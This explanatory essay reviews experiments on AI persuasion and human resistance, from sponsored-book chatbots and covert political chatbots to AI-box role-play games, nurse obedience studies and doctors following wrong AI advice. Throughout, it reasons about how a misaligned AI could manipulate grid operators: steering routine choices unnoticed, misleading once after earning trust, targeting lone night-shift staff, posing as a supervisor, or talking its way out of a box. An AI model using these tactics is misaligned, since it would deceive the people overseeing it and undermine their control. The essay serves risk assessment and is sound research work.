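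About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and detected no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

The AI increased donations far more here than in the petition experiments. One likely reason is that it argued for the donation itself, whereas the earlier models argued for a signature and participants were asked for money only afterwards. The studies also used different models and charities, so the comparison is only suggestive.

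### Choosing a book and paying for it

Shopping allows a cleaner comparison between a choice that costs nothing and one that costs something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to keep from a large catalogue. Most did not know that the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, and others used a chatbot.

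| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who picked one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The effect came from the conversation, since merely listing the sponsored books first made little difference. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce it. Only 22.3% of people reported some bias when the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and only 14.6% did when it was also trying to hide that it was doing so, though its success rate then fell by a third.

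The researchers next offered each participant $1 to give up the book. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbot had strongly influenced which book people took, but it had no detectable effect on whether they would turn down a dollar to keep it. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money.

Salvi and colleagues, however, argue that if participants had only been going along with the chatbot, they would have readily swapped its choice for cash. Instead, they valued their books as much as people who had chosen freely. Most who kept the book also still kept it after learning which titles were sponsored, although the share keeping it was about 5 percentage points lower in the persuasion groups. The influence was therefore real and fairly stable, but it applied to a choice between options that cost the participant the same.

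Operators make many choices on which they have no strong view, such as which of two power lines to take out of service first. An AI could suggest an answer each time, and the operator might follow the suggestions without noticing a pattern. The book experiment suggests that steering these choices would be much easier than getting the same operator to break a rule.

### Google DeepMind's money tasks

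The nine Google DeepMind studies by Akbulut and colleagues each ended with a request for money. After discussing a public policy, participants could give part of a bonus to a campaign group that shared their final view. After discussing health supplements, they could give up part of a bonus for a trial of the one they preferred. After discussing two investment funds, they could stake an extra £1 (or a similar sum in dollars or rupees) on the plan they had just drawn up. The groups, supplements and funds were fictitious, but participants didn't know that.

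The table compares people who read one-sided information cards with people who talked to an AI instructed to use manipulative techniques. The middle columns count only people who started on the opposite side.

| Subject | Switched sides: cards | Switched sides: AI | Put up money: cards | Put up money: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
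| Health | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed significantly more minds than the cards did in all three subjects, but it had a significant effect on money only in finance. The finance task was also the only one in which participants could profit from putting up money. They stood to double their pound if the plan did well and lose half of it if the plan did badly, so the stake was closer to a bet than a sacrifice. In the other two tasks, participants had to give up the money for good, and the AI had no detectable advantage.

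The donation contest, which compared the AI with a neutral conversation instead of one-sided cards, did find a large effect on giving. Together, the studies suggest that AI can persuade people to give up small sums when it argues directly for doing so, but that changing people's opinions doesn't reliably change how they spend their money.

Differences between countries support this. Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and US to commit themselves, both in principle and with money, on public policy and health, even though the conversations and cards had strengthened their existing views less often.

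The model was about as successful at getting people to put up money when it was given only a hidden goal as when it was told to use manipulative techniques. This held in all three subjects, even though in the public policy studies the model used such techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to, compared with 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. Conversations that appealed to guilt or fear tended to be less successful, but this is only a correlation, and the model may have tried such appeals on people who were already resisting.

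### Getting people to listen

Outside a study, most people never sit through a persuasive conversation with an AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tried to measure how much difference that makes.

Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks over eight weeks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject arose naturally, for instance in a conversation about jobs. A second group kept the unmodified chatbot. A third group also kept it, but had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

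Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation moved it by 21.

Part of the explanation is that participants seldom saw the covert arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it. Exposure was this low even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the app, because only a third of participants had seen the arguments in the first five weeks.

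But the arguments also had little effect on the people who received them. The estimated effect among those who received at least one was 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

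Participants also noticed some of it. Those who used the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

A determined company might do better, because the instruction was deliberately restrained, the researchers did not train the model specifically to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. On the other hand, many Americans have no settled view on basic income, and participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

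Tadepalli uses public events to argue that AI persuasion has had limited reach. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet in important races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign had a chatbot text voters, and 1.7% replied. Foreign influence campaigns did no better. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering.

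Some of this evidence is weak. Seeing an advertisement made with AI is different from talking to an AI, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. OpenAI's first report also dates from 2024, well before AI was beating champion debaters. The text-message figure is more informative because it concerns the kind of persuasion that works best in experiments. Tadepalli reports that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, so the chatbot rarely got people's attention but could hold it when it did.

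Simon puts attention first among several bottlenecks, because a campaign must still pay to reach people even when the AI itself is almost free. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 for each voter won over, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

There are good replies to this argument when the target is an operator. Campaigns need to reach millions of people, but an AI seeking control of a particular system might need to reach only a handful, and it may already have their attention. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the imagined target is a politician who has come to regard an AI as their smartest adviser. Likewise, an AI that helps run a power grid would already be discussing the grid with its operators.

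The field experiment is still somewhat reassuring about slow, covert persuasion at work, because brief asides had very little effect even on the people who received them. An AI would probably need longer exchanges, which a colleague or an auditor could spot more easily.

Another reply is that experiments may understate what AI can do, because researchers have to follow ethical rules. Linch points to a covert study by researchers in Zurich on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. Accounts run by GPT-4o changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's human users did. When OpenAI tested the same model in-house on similar material, it scored at about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Linch argues that an AI trying to seize power would not follow research ethics either, so the Zurich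 study may be more realistic than OpenAI's test.

The two percentiles measure different things, since the Reddit study counted people who said they had changed their minds and OpenAI had contractors rate written arguments. The forum's users had also come looking for arguments. The comparison still shows that a model free to invent a sympathetic identity has an advantage that most experiments don't allow. But Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined.

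### How developers judge the danger

AI developers have to decide how much persuasive ability is too much, and the gap between opinion and action makes their measurements hard to interpret. OpenAI's 2023 framework defined its "critical" level of persuasive ability by the effect on people's behaviour. The contractors' ratings of written arguments could not show whether a model was near that level, because the test did not require anyone to change their mind or act.

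When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, it said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as investigating misuse and restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. Those measures suit risks from customers, but they offer little protection against a model that persuades people for its own purposes.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets out which AI abilities call for extra precautions. The new threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The manipulation results the company published for Gemini 3 Pro came from the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues.

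Those studies resemble the dangerous situation more closely than ratings of essays do, since they include real conversations and some money. But they measure the AI's effect relative to the information cards, so a result can look reassuring because the cards were persuasive. In the health studies, the cards were customer reviews and were unusually persuasive. Among people whose existing preference matched the one being promoted, the cards strengthened that preference in 58%, compared with 50% for the AI that had only a hidden goal.

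Rare acts are harder to study. In the worked example, persuasion raised the share of people willing to do something extreme from 0.06% to 0.3%. A study would need roughly 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, and the nine Google DeepMind studies together had about 3,400 in each group. The usual ethical limits would also rule out such a study.

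## Targets who are paid to refuse or to be right

Participants in the petition and donation experiments had little reason to resist the AI, since giving in cost them pennies at most. Operators have reasons to resist, which doubters often cite, but how well those reasons protect them depends on what their employer rewards.

Some people are rewarded for being right, and others for refusing. An engineer diagnosing a fault gets credit for finding the true cause, whatever it is, so she has good reason to listen to a colleague with a theory. A doorman with orders to admit nobody after midnight gains nothing by working out that a late arrival is harmless, and he can do his job without listening to what the person says.

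Grid operators are rewarded for refusing, because of the rule about a second signature, and for being right, because they are responsible for keeping the power on. An AI trying to get a protective device disabled could argue, without challenging the rule, that the device was about to cause a blackout.

### Paid for correct answers

A quiz is a convenient way to study people who want to be right, because most of the questions have known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online and paid 888 of them for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-option questions. Of these 888, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 354 chatted with another participant, who earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer that participant was arguing for.

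On each question, the persuader had to argue for either the correct answer or the wrong one, assigned at random. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The researchers banned web searches and AI tools.

| Quiz taker's partner | Chose the persuader's answer: honest advice | Chose the persuader's answer: deceptive advice | Correct answers: honest advice | Correct answers: deceptive advice |
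|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None | – | – | 70.2% (no advice) | 70.2% (no advice) |

Many of the people who chose the persuader's answer would have picked it anyway, so it is more useful to compare quiz takers who received advice with those who worked alone. Claude's deceptive advice cut the share of correct answers by 15.1 percentage points, about twice the 7.8-point drop caused by human persuaders. Its honest advice raised the share by 12.2 points, compared with 7.8 for honest advice from humans. Quiz takers still got more than half of the questions right when Claude was trying to mislead them.

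This comes close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted would not happen, since the AI beat humans at getting people to act against their own financial interest. But the quiz takers did so by mistake, and their human persuaders were untrained participants. The humans also wrote only about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. In an exploratory analysis, Claude's advantage was most clearly linked to words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely".

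Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up with DeepSeek v3. Its deceptive advice lowered the share of correct answers by 17.5 percentage points compared with a new group working alone. On the question types that both studies used, people followed deceptive advice 34.7% of the time when it came from DeepSeek and 28.2% when it came from humans. DeepSeek's honest advice had no clear advantage over the humans'. The human figures came from the earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned to human or AI advice.

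Wanting to be right gave the quiz takers some defence. At first, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed the human persuaders, but this lead shrank by roughly a point with each question, mainly because Claude's deceptive arguments became less effective. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, overall compliance with Claude was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Resisting a human persuader in this way made no such difference.

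### When the target cannot check

Half of Claude's advice in the quiz was deceptive. Across all the questions, the people who talked to it got about 69% of their answers right, only slightly less than people working alone.

Suppose instead that the adviser had been honest on nine questions out of ten. If people had responded to each kind of advice as they did in the experiment, their share of correct answers would have been

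0.9 × 82.4% + 0.1 × 55.1% ≈ 80%,

which is ten points better than working alone. Anyone who wanted the money should listen to an adviser like that, and the more they wanted it, the more closely they should listen. They would then be exposed on the tenth question. The calculation probably understates the exposure, because people would presumably come to trust an adviser that was nearly always right. An AI that had given an operator good advice all year and needed to mislead them once would be in a strong position, and the operator's conscientiousness would be part of the reason.

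A reward can make people try harder, but it can't give them information they lack. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied what people could find out about the AI advising them. Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability. Students in a pre-test had got only 47% of these right, about the same as tossing a coin. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI. On every question before the last, it argued for the correct answer with one group and for the wrong answer with another.

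Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned whom to trust. They followed an AI with a good record 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. Participants who never saw the correct answers followed the consistently wrong AI 48% of the time and the consistently helpful one no more often, at 38%. Trust tended to start high and to fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. These experiments varied feedback, not payment, but they show the difficulty a well-motivated target faces in judging an AI without feedback. Operators get quick feedback on some of their work, such as a forecast of tonight's demand, which they can check by morning, but advice about a rare emergency may go untested for years.

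Even perfect reasoning isn't a complete defence against persuasion. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a game in which a target chooses one of three policies while missing some of the facts about them. The researchers arranged the facts so that the target first prefers policy C but would prefer B if it knew everything. If it learns only two particular facts, it prefers A, the policy the persuader wants.

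One of their targets was a simple program that changed its choice only when new information justified it, so flattery and confident language had no effect. OpenAI's o3 model did very well against this program when it could see what the program knew and valued, because it only had to disclose the right facts and withhold the rest. When o3 had to discover this by asking, it did no better than chance. Human targets were easier for o3 to persuade. It outperformed human persuaders with them, significantly so when it could see what the target knew and valued, and the researchers suspect that rhetoric made up for its poor questioning.

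An AI that shares an operator's screens and logs would know a lot about what the operator knows, so its situation would be closer to the version of the game that o3 played well.

None of these experiments compared people rewarded for accuracy with people who weren't, so the effect of the reward is unknown. It may well help on balance, but it leaves the target open to any argument that sounds good and they can't test. Someone whose only job is to refuse can admit the AI is probably right and still say no.

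### The AI-box games

The best-known test of whether such a person can be persuaded is a role-playing game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, devised it in 2002 after repeated arguments with people who suggested keeping a dangerous AI in a "box", a sealed computer whose only link to the world was a text channel to its makers. When he answered that a sufficiently intelligent AI would persuade them to let it out, they replied that they could always say no. So he offered to play the AI, by text chat, against a gatekeeper who had resolved in advance not to release it.

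His rules are strict about what counts as a win:

- The players talk for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper has to stay engaged for that time.
- The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper may refuse for good reasons, bad reasons or none, and may drop out of character to do it.
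- The gatekeeper alone decides, with no committee to consult.
- Neither player may reveal what happened, apart from the result, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky wrote these rules down after his first two games. For those games, the players had agreed only to secrecy and the minimum time, but he says he followed the restrictions on the AI player anyway.

In the first game, in March 2002, Yudkowsky would have owed the gatekeeper $10 if he had failed, but the gatekeeper let him out. In July he won again, against a different gatekeeper and with $20 at stake. People then began offering him thousands of dollars (his example is $5,000) if he could persuade them. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports playing three games for stakes like these, after checking that his opponents could afford to lose. He won the first, lost the next two and gave up, partly because he disliked what the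 effort was doing to him.

The gatekeeper who lost the high-stakes game later said he had gone in intending not to care about the money, because he was curious to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky could not have beaten anyone with a real outside motive to win, whether money or reputation, and that overconfidence had led Yudkowsky to accept the two later challenges.

Other people have since played the AI. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage described one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, following an earlier loss as the AI. Challengers then bid for the next games. The two highest bidders each paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 if they had given in, but Tuxedage lost to both. A later win as the AI brought Tuxedage's overall record to three wins and three losses, including two wins in five games as the AI.

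Before the two paid games, the gatekeepers put Tuxedage's chances of winning at 2% and below 1%, while Tuxedage expected a 90% chance in one game and 85% in the other. Both gatekeepers held out but said it had been close, and afterwards they thought Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time. Tuxedage suggested another reason for their praise, which is that people who have paid a lot for something like to think it was good.

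A more recent game had no money at stake. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer writing as Datawitch describes being certain of winning against a housemate, Ra, but giving in after about four hours.

### The dispute over what the games show

Those who find the AI player's wins alarming point first to how badly handicapped the player was. The player was a human of ordinary or somewhat better persuasive ability, had only a few hours, and faced someone who could win by repeating one word. Datawitch points out that a real gatekeeper would have to hold out every working day against something far more capable. Yudkowsky adds that people who can't imagine an argument that would move them have learned only that they failed to think of one. One of Tuxedage's winning gatekeepers reached the same conclusion after nearly losing.

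A single honest win in the AI-box games refutes the claim Yudkowsky set out to test, that no words could ever persuade a determined person to open the box. But the risk to a power grid depends on how often such persuasion succeeds, and the games provide almost no evidence about that.

Even the success rate is uncertain. The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts it at about half, which matches the combined record of Yudkowsky and Tuxedage, who won five of their ten games as the AI. But Tuxedage thought in 2013 that a great many games had been played and that the AI had rarely won. Several readers who responded to Datawitch's account had easily won as gatekeepers, and one wondered how many such results go unreported because nobody finds them interesting. The players were also unusual in that most had read a lot about dangerous AI, and several took part to see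 how anyone could lose.

The sceptics' best evidence is what happened when the money became serious. Yudkowsky won both of his games for $10 or $20 but only one of three for thousands. That fits the idea that a real reason to refuse defeats the persuader, but five games can't establish it. If the stakes had made no difference and Yudkowsky was going to win three of the five games regardless, the chance that both of the cheap games would be among his wins is

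3 ÷ 10 = 30%,

because there are ten ways to pick two games out of five, and three of them pick two wins. The indifferent gatekeeper arguably belongs with the low-stakes players. Moving him there gives three wins in three games against unmotivated gatekeepers and none in two against motivated ones, which chance would produce 10% of the time. No split of five games with three wins could give stronger evidence than that. He also explained his motives after the result was known, when it's easy for anyone to remember caring less.

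Tuxedage's two losses in games played for money fit the same pattern, but each may have another explanation. In one game, the players had changed the rules to let the gatekeeper, rather than the AI player, decide what was true in the story. Tuxedage blamed the other loss on having published too much about earlier games, which let the gatekeeper prepare.

Games with large bets may also be unrealistic, because they can make giving in harder than it would be for a real guard. Suppose the AI player convinces the gatekeeper that, within the story, releasing the AI would be right. A real guard who came to believe this would have a reason to open the box. A player with $5,000 at stake still has a reason to refuse, because the money is real and the story's happy ending is worth nothing to them. Without a bet, giving in is too easy, because the player loses nothing and knows that no dangerous machine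 will get loose.

Real guards would usually have more to lose than a bet, including a career and perhaps their liberty. They would also believe the danger was real. That belief is a strong reason to refuse, but it also gives weight to the AI's promises and threats, which a player can dismiss as fiction.

Because the transcripts are not public, outsiders can't rule out dull explanations, such as a private bribe or a gatekeeper who gave in to help publicise the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that nobody could read a transcript and decide that they would not have been persuaded. Datawitch defends it by saying that both players would have talked differently with an audience in mind. One of Datawitch's readers suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and answer a few questions about these possibilities. Outsiders have done something similar for Tuxedage, reading the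 logs of some games and confirming that the players had followed the rules. Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that the world would look different if a few hours of talk could wear down a person's commitments. A reader of Datawitch's post gave the example of prisons, where inmates talk to staff every day but very rarely talk their way out. The comparison is fair for human persuaders, though a prison guard is seldom the only barrier between an inmate and the street. It suggests that persuaders would succeed less often against people doing a real job than they did in the games, but it doesn't show what would happen with a persuader much better than any inmate.

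Two other readers offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could make them open the box. An AI player with a better than one-in-eleven chance of winning would profit on average, and one of the two readers predicted that nobody would accept. The offers show confidence, but both sides already expect that a gatekeeper who could lose $10,000 would be hard to persuade.

A third reader thought the staff at AI companies who read a model's output and decide whether it is safe to give the model contact with the outside world were overconfident about their resistance to being misled. Unlike the gatekeeper in the box games, they can't always refuse, because a company that released nothing would have no products. Their employers need them to approve safe models and stop dangerous ones, so they are rewarded for being right, and the quiz experiments may be a better guide to their weaknesses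 than the box games are.

No published experiment appears to have put a real AI in front of a gatekeeper with a cash reward for refusing. Liu and colleagues used real AI systems and real money, but their quiz takers had no reason to prefer one answer until they had worked out which was correct. The box games had gatekeepers with a reason to refuse, but people played the AI. In an experiment that combined the two, typing a release phrase into a chat window would harm nobody, but the conversations might be an obstacle. The original box-game rules free the AI player from ordinary ethical limits, and players on both sides have described the experience as exhausting or upsetting, so an ethics board might reasonably refuse to let an AI do that to paid volunteers.

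## Does professional training make people harder to persuade?

The people in the quizzes and the box games had little or no training for their roles, while a grid operator may have trained for years. That training could help an operator recognise false claims about the equipment and notice requests that depart from rehearsed procedures. Operators also usually have colleagues to consult, and they could lose a job or a licence for breaking the rules.

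Training could also make operators easier to persuade, because it teaches them to follow instructions from the proper source, and to follow them quickly in an emergency. An operator who hears that a line will fail in 90 seconds may act before asking why.

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers can use sugar pills and mannequins to find out whether professionals will do something dangerous.

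### The nurses and the telephone call

In an experiment published in 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man calling himself "Dr Smith" telephone 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. None of the nurses had met him. He asked each one to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten from the medicine cabinet, saying he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

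According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, the nurses had several reasons to refuse. They couldn't confirm who the caller was, hospital rules forbade giving medication on a telephoned order, Astroten was not on the ward's stock list, and the label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose. Still, 21 of the 22 set out to give the drug, which was a harmless placebo. A hidden observer stopped each of them before any reached a patient.

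Interviews afterwards showed that about half of the 21 nurses had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed, but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when nurses refused, so the rule against telephone orders had stopped working in practice.

The researchers described the same situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is loose, because most of this group were students, they worked elsewhere, and they had no impatient doctor on the phone. Still, it is a reason to be careful with professionals' predictions about whether they would refuse.

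Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 under conditions closer to ordinary hospital work, and got nearly the opposite result.

| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never met | Someone using the name of a real doctor they knew |
| Drug | Astroten, which did not exist | Valium, which they knew well |
| Colleagues | Nobody at hand to ask | Free to consult |
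| Nurses who went to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

The gap is far too large to be chance, but the second study changed three things at once, so it can't show which mattered. The caller's name seems the least likely explanation, since an order from a known doctor should carry more authority than one from a stranger. The familiar drug probably helped, because a nurse who has given Valium many times knows the normal dose and is less likely to overlook a dangerous one. The colleagues may also have helped, since a nurse with a vague doubt could find out whether anyone shared it.

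If that reading is right, training protects operators best when they know the equipment and someone else is in the room. An AI trying to get a protective device disabled could avoid those conditions by making a request about newly installed software to an operator working alone at night. That situation would be closer to the Astroten study than to the Valium study.

Two nurses out of 18 is also less comforting than it looks. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1% and 35%. Even at the observed rate of 11%, a caller who tried six nurses separately would have an even chance of finding one who complied:

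1 − (16 ÷ 18)⁶ ≈ 51%.

Fear of punishment seems to work mainly by making people check their orders. Nurses interviewed for *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* worried most about legal trouble and their standing at work, so they often verified doctors' orders in pairs. On busy wards they sometimes skipped the check and followed routine instead. The same fear led some to hide mistakes, and such concealment would help an AI that had already persuaded an operator to commit a small violation.

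### Rank and obedience

Dr Smith barely argued, relying instead on a title and a claim of urgency. The psychologist Stanley Milgram had similarly used a laboratory and an official-looking experimenter. In his best-known study, at Yale in the early 1960s, the experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but 65% of the volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

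When Jerry Burger repeated Milgram's obedience study in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, 70% of participants were prepared to go further, compared with 82.5% at that point in the original. Critics who searched Milgram's archives found that many participants had doubted the shocks were real, and that the doubters were more likely to continue. This weakens Milgram's study as evidence that people will knowingly harm others when told to. It also tested members of the public in a strange situation, so it shows how obedient people may be when they start a job, before training changes that.

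Simulated emergencies are more useful evidence, because the people in them are doing what they trained for. *Errors During Resuscitation* (Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues, 2017) tested 48 hospital teams as they treated a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician came in and ordered a heart drug at the wrong dose and by the wrong route. Exactly half of the teams followed the order.

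Teams were more likely to go along when they challenged the actor poorly or when the actor was more domineering. The rate also differed between hospitals, which suggests that the workplace matters as well as the individual. In another simulation, reported in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), most trainee anaesthetists obeyed a supervisor's order to give blood to a patient who had refused it on religious grounds. Most did not question the order even when the researchers had set up a less hierarchical team beforehand.

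Like Rank and Jacobson's nurses, these teams had colleagues around them, but half of the teams still made the mistake. One possible explanation is that the nurses could consult someone after the caller had hung up, while the teams had the senior physician in the room and a patient who was getting worse. Colleagues may protect people much less when the authority is part of the conversation. An AI that shared a control room's messages and alarms would be part of most conversations there.

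Results for trainees vary. Simply Psychology describes a 2022 simulation in which an actor played a senior anaesthesiologist who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. Of the 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students, 38 challenged the doctor directly. Speaking up about someone else's mistake may be easier than refusing an order.

An AI has no rank of its own, but it could pose as a supervisor, or an employer could give it authority by telling staff to follow its recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. That instruction might also make operators feel less responsible for a step, because they could say afterwards that the system had recommended it. Dr Smith's promise to sign for the drug himself may have had a similar effect. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, cites a 1995 study in which nurses who defied improper orders felt more personally responsible than those who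 obeyed.

### Teaching staff to be suspicious

Nurses spend years learning about drugs, but employers usually give staff much less training in resisting manipulation. A typical programme consists of an annual online course and simulated phishing, in which staff receive imitations of the emails criminals use to get people to click a harmful link or reveal a password. Anyone who clicks on one sees a short lesson.

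*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) is the largest randomised test of phishing training with a proper control group. It followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, including doctors, nurses and office staff. The hospital randomly divided them into five groups of about 3,950 and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails in all. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson that was either interactive or plain text, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

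Across the ten emails, the groups that received lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The email's content made a much bigger difference, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. The researchers found no sign that people who had recently taken the annual course did better than people who were overdue for it.

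In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. A small improvement per email does little against repeated attempts. If a lesson lowers the chance of clicking from 14% to 12%, and each email is an independent trial, then the chance of clicking on at least one of eight falls only from 70% to 64%. (The real total was lower because some people clicked repeatedly while others never did.)

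The effect was weak partly because hardly anyone received much training. Only people who clicked saw a lesson, and more than half of visits to the lesson page lasted less than ten seconds. Employees who completed the interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish such lessons may be more careful to begin with. Those who completed more of the plain-text lessons were more likely to click later.

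Earlier trials also found little benefit. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees in which those who received lessons failed more often than those who did not. In a smaller follow-up, lessons helped slightly, but no more than an email warning people that future failures would have consequences, so the reminder seems to have mattered more than the content of the lessons.

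The phishing trials cast doubt on the idea that a company could protect its operators by adding a course on AI manipulation to the annual schedule. Attackers get into real organisations by tricking employees who have taken such courses. But the trials don't show that professional training is useless against persuasion. The staff were reading email while trying to do something else, and clicking a link about vacation policy takes a second and feels harmless. A grid operator knows that disabling a protective device is serious.

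### Doctors and mistaken AI advice

Researchers have studied doctors' responses to AI advice more closely than any other profession's. The experiments that follow tested whether doctors would reject advice that sounded convincing but was wrong, not whether an AI could talk them out of doing their duty.

Expertise gave strong protection against wrong AI advice in one of the largest studies, published by Orson Xu and colleagues in August 2026. Nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with the help of an AI that explained its reasoning. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, wrong advice with an explanation reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, which suggests that practice matters as well as classroom knowledge. Xu's explanation is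 that experts can compare the AI's reasoning with what they already know, while novices treat that reasoning as part of the evidence.

The physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis, particularly if the answer came with an explanation. Operators will often see the AI's answer first too, because an AI that monitors the grid may report a fault and its likely cause before anyone in the control room has noticed a problem.

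Other experiments found less protection. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but the course did not fully protect them from the errors.

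Experience reduced the damage without preventing it in a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
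| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists lost 37 points and the inexperienced ones 60. The system displayed a wrong category after a run of correct ones, and nobody argued with the radiologists or pressured them. Contrary evidence doesn't always help. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians kept trusting an AI's wrong classification of patients when the results in front of them contradicted it.

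The wording of advice can also mislead people. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, gave sample questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who said they had medical training. Participants answered, read an analysis by one of eight AI models, and could then change their answer. They changed it in 27.6% of 939 cases. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 2.8% of cases participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

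That figure is low partly because many participants didn't start with a correct answer and because the models were usually right. Among participants who did start with the correct answer, 10.3% of those who read an analysis that reached a wrong answer switched to a wrong answer, as did 5.6% of those who read an analysis that reached the correct one. One participant dropped a correct answer after focusing on a single phrase in the AI's account of how cervical cancer develops.

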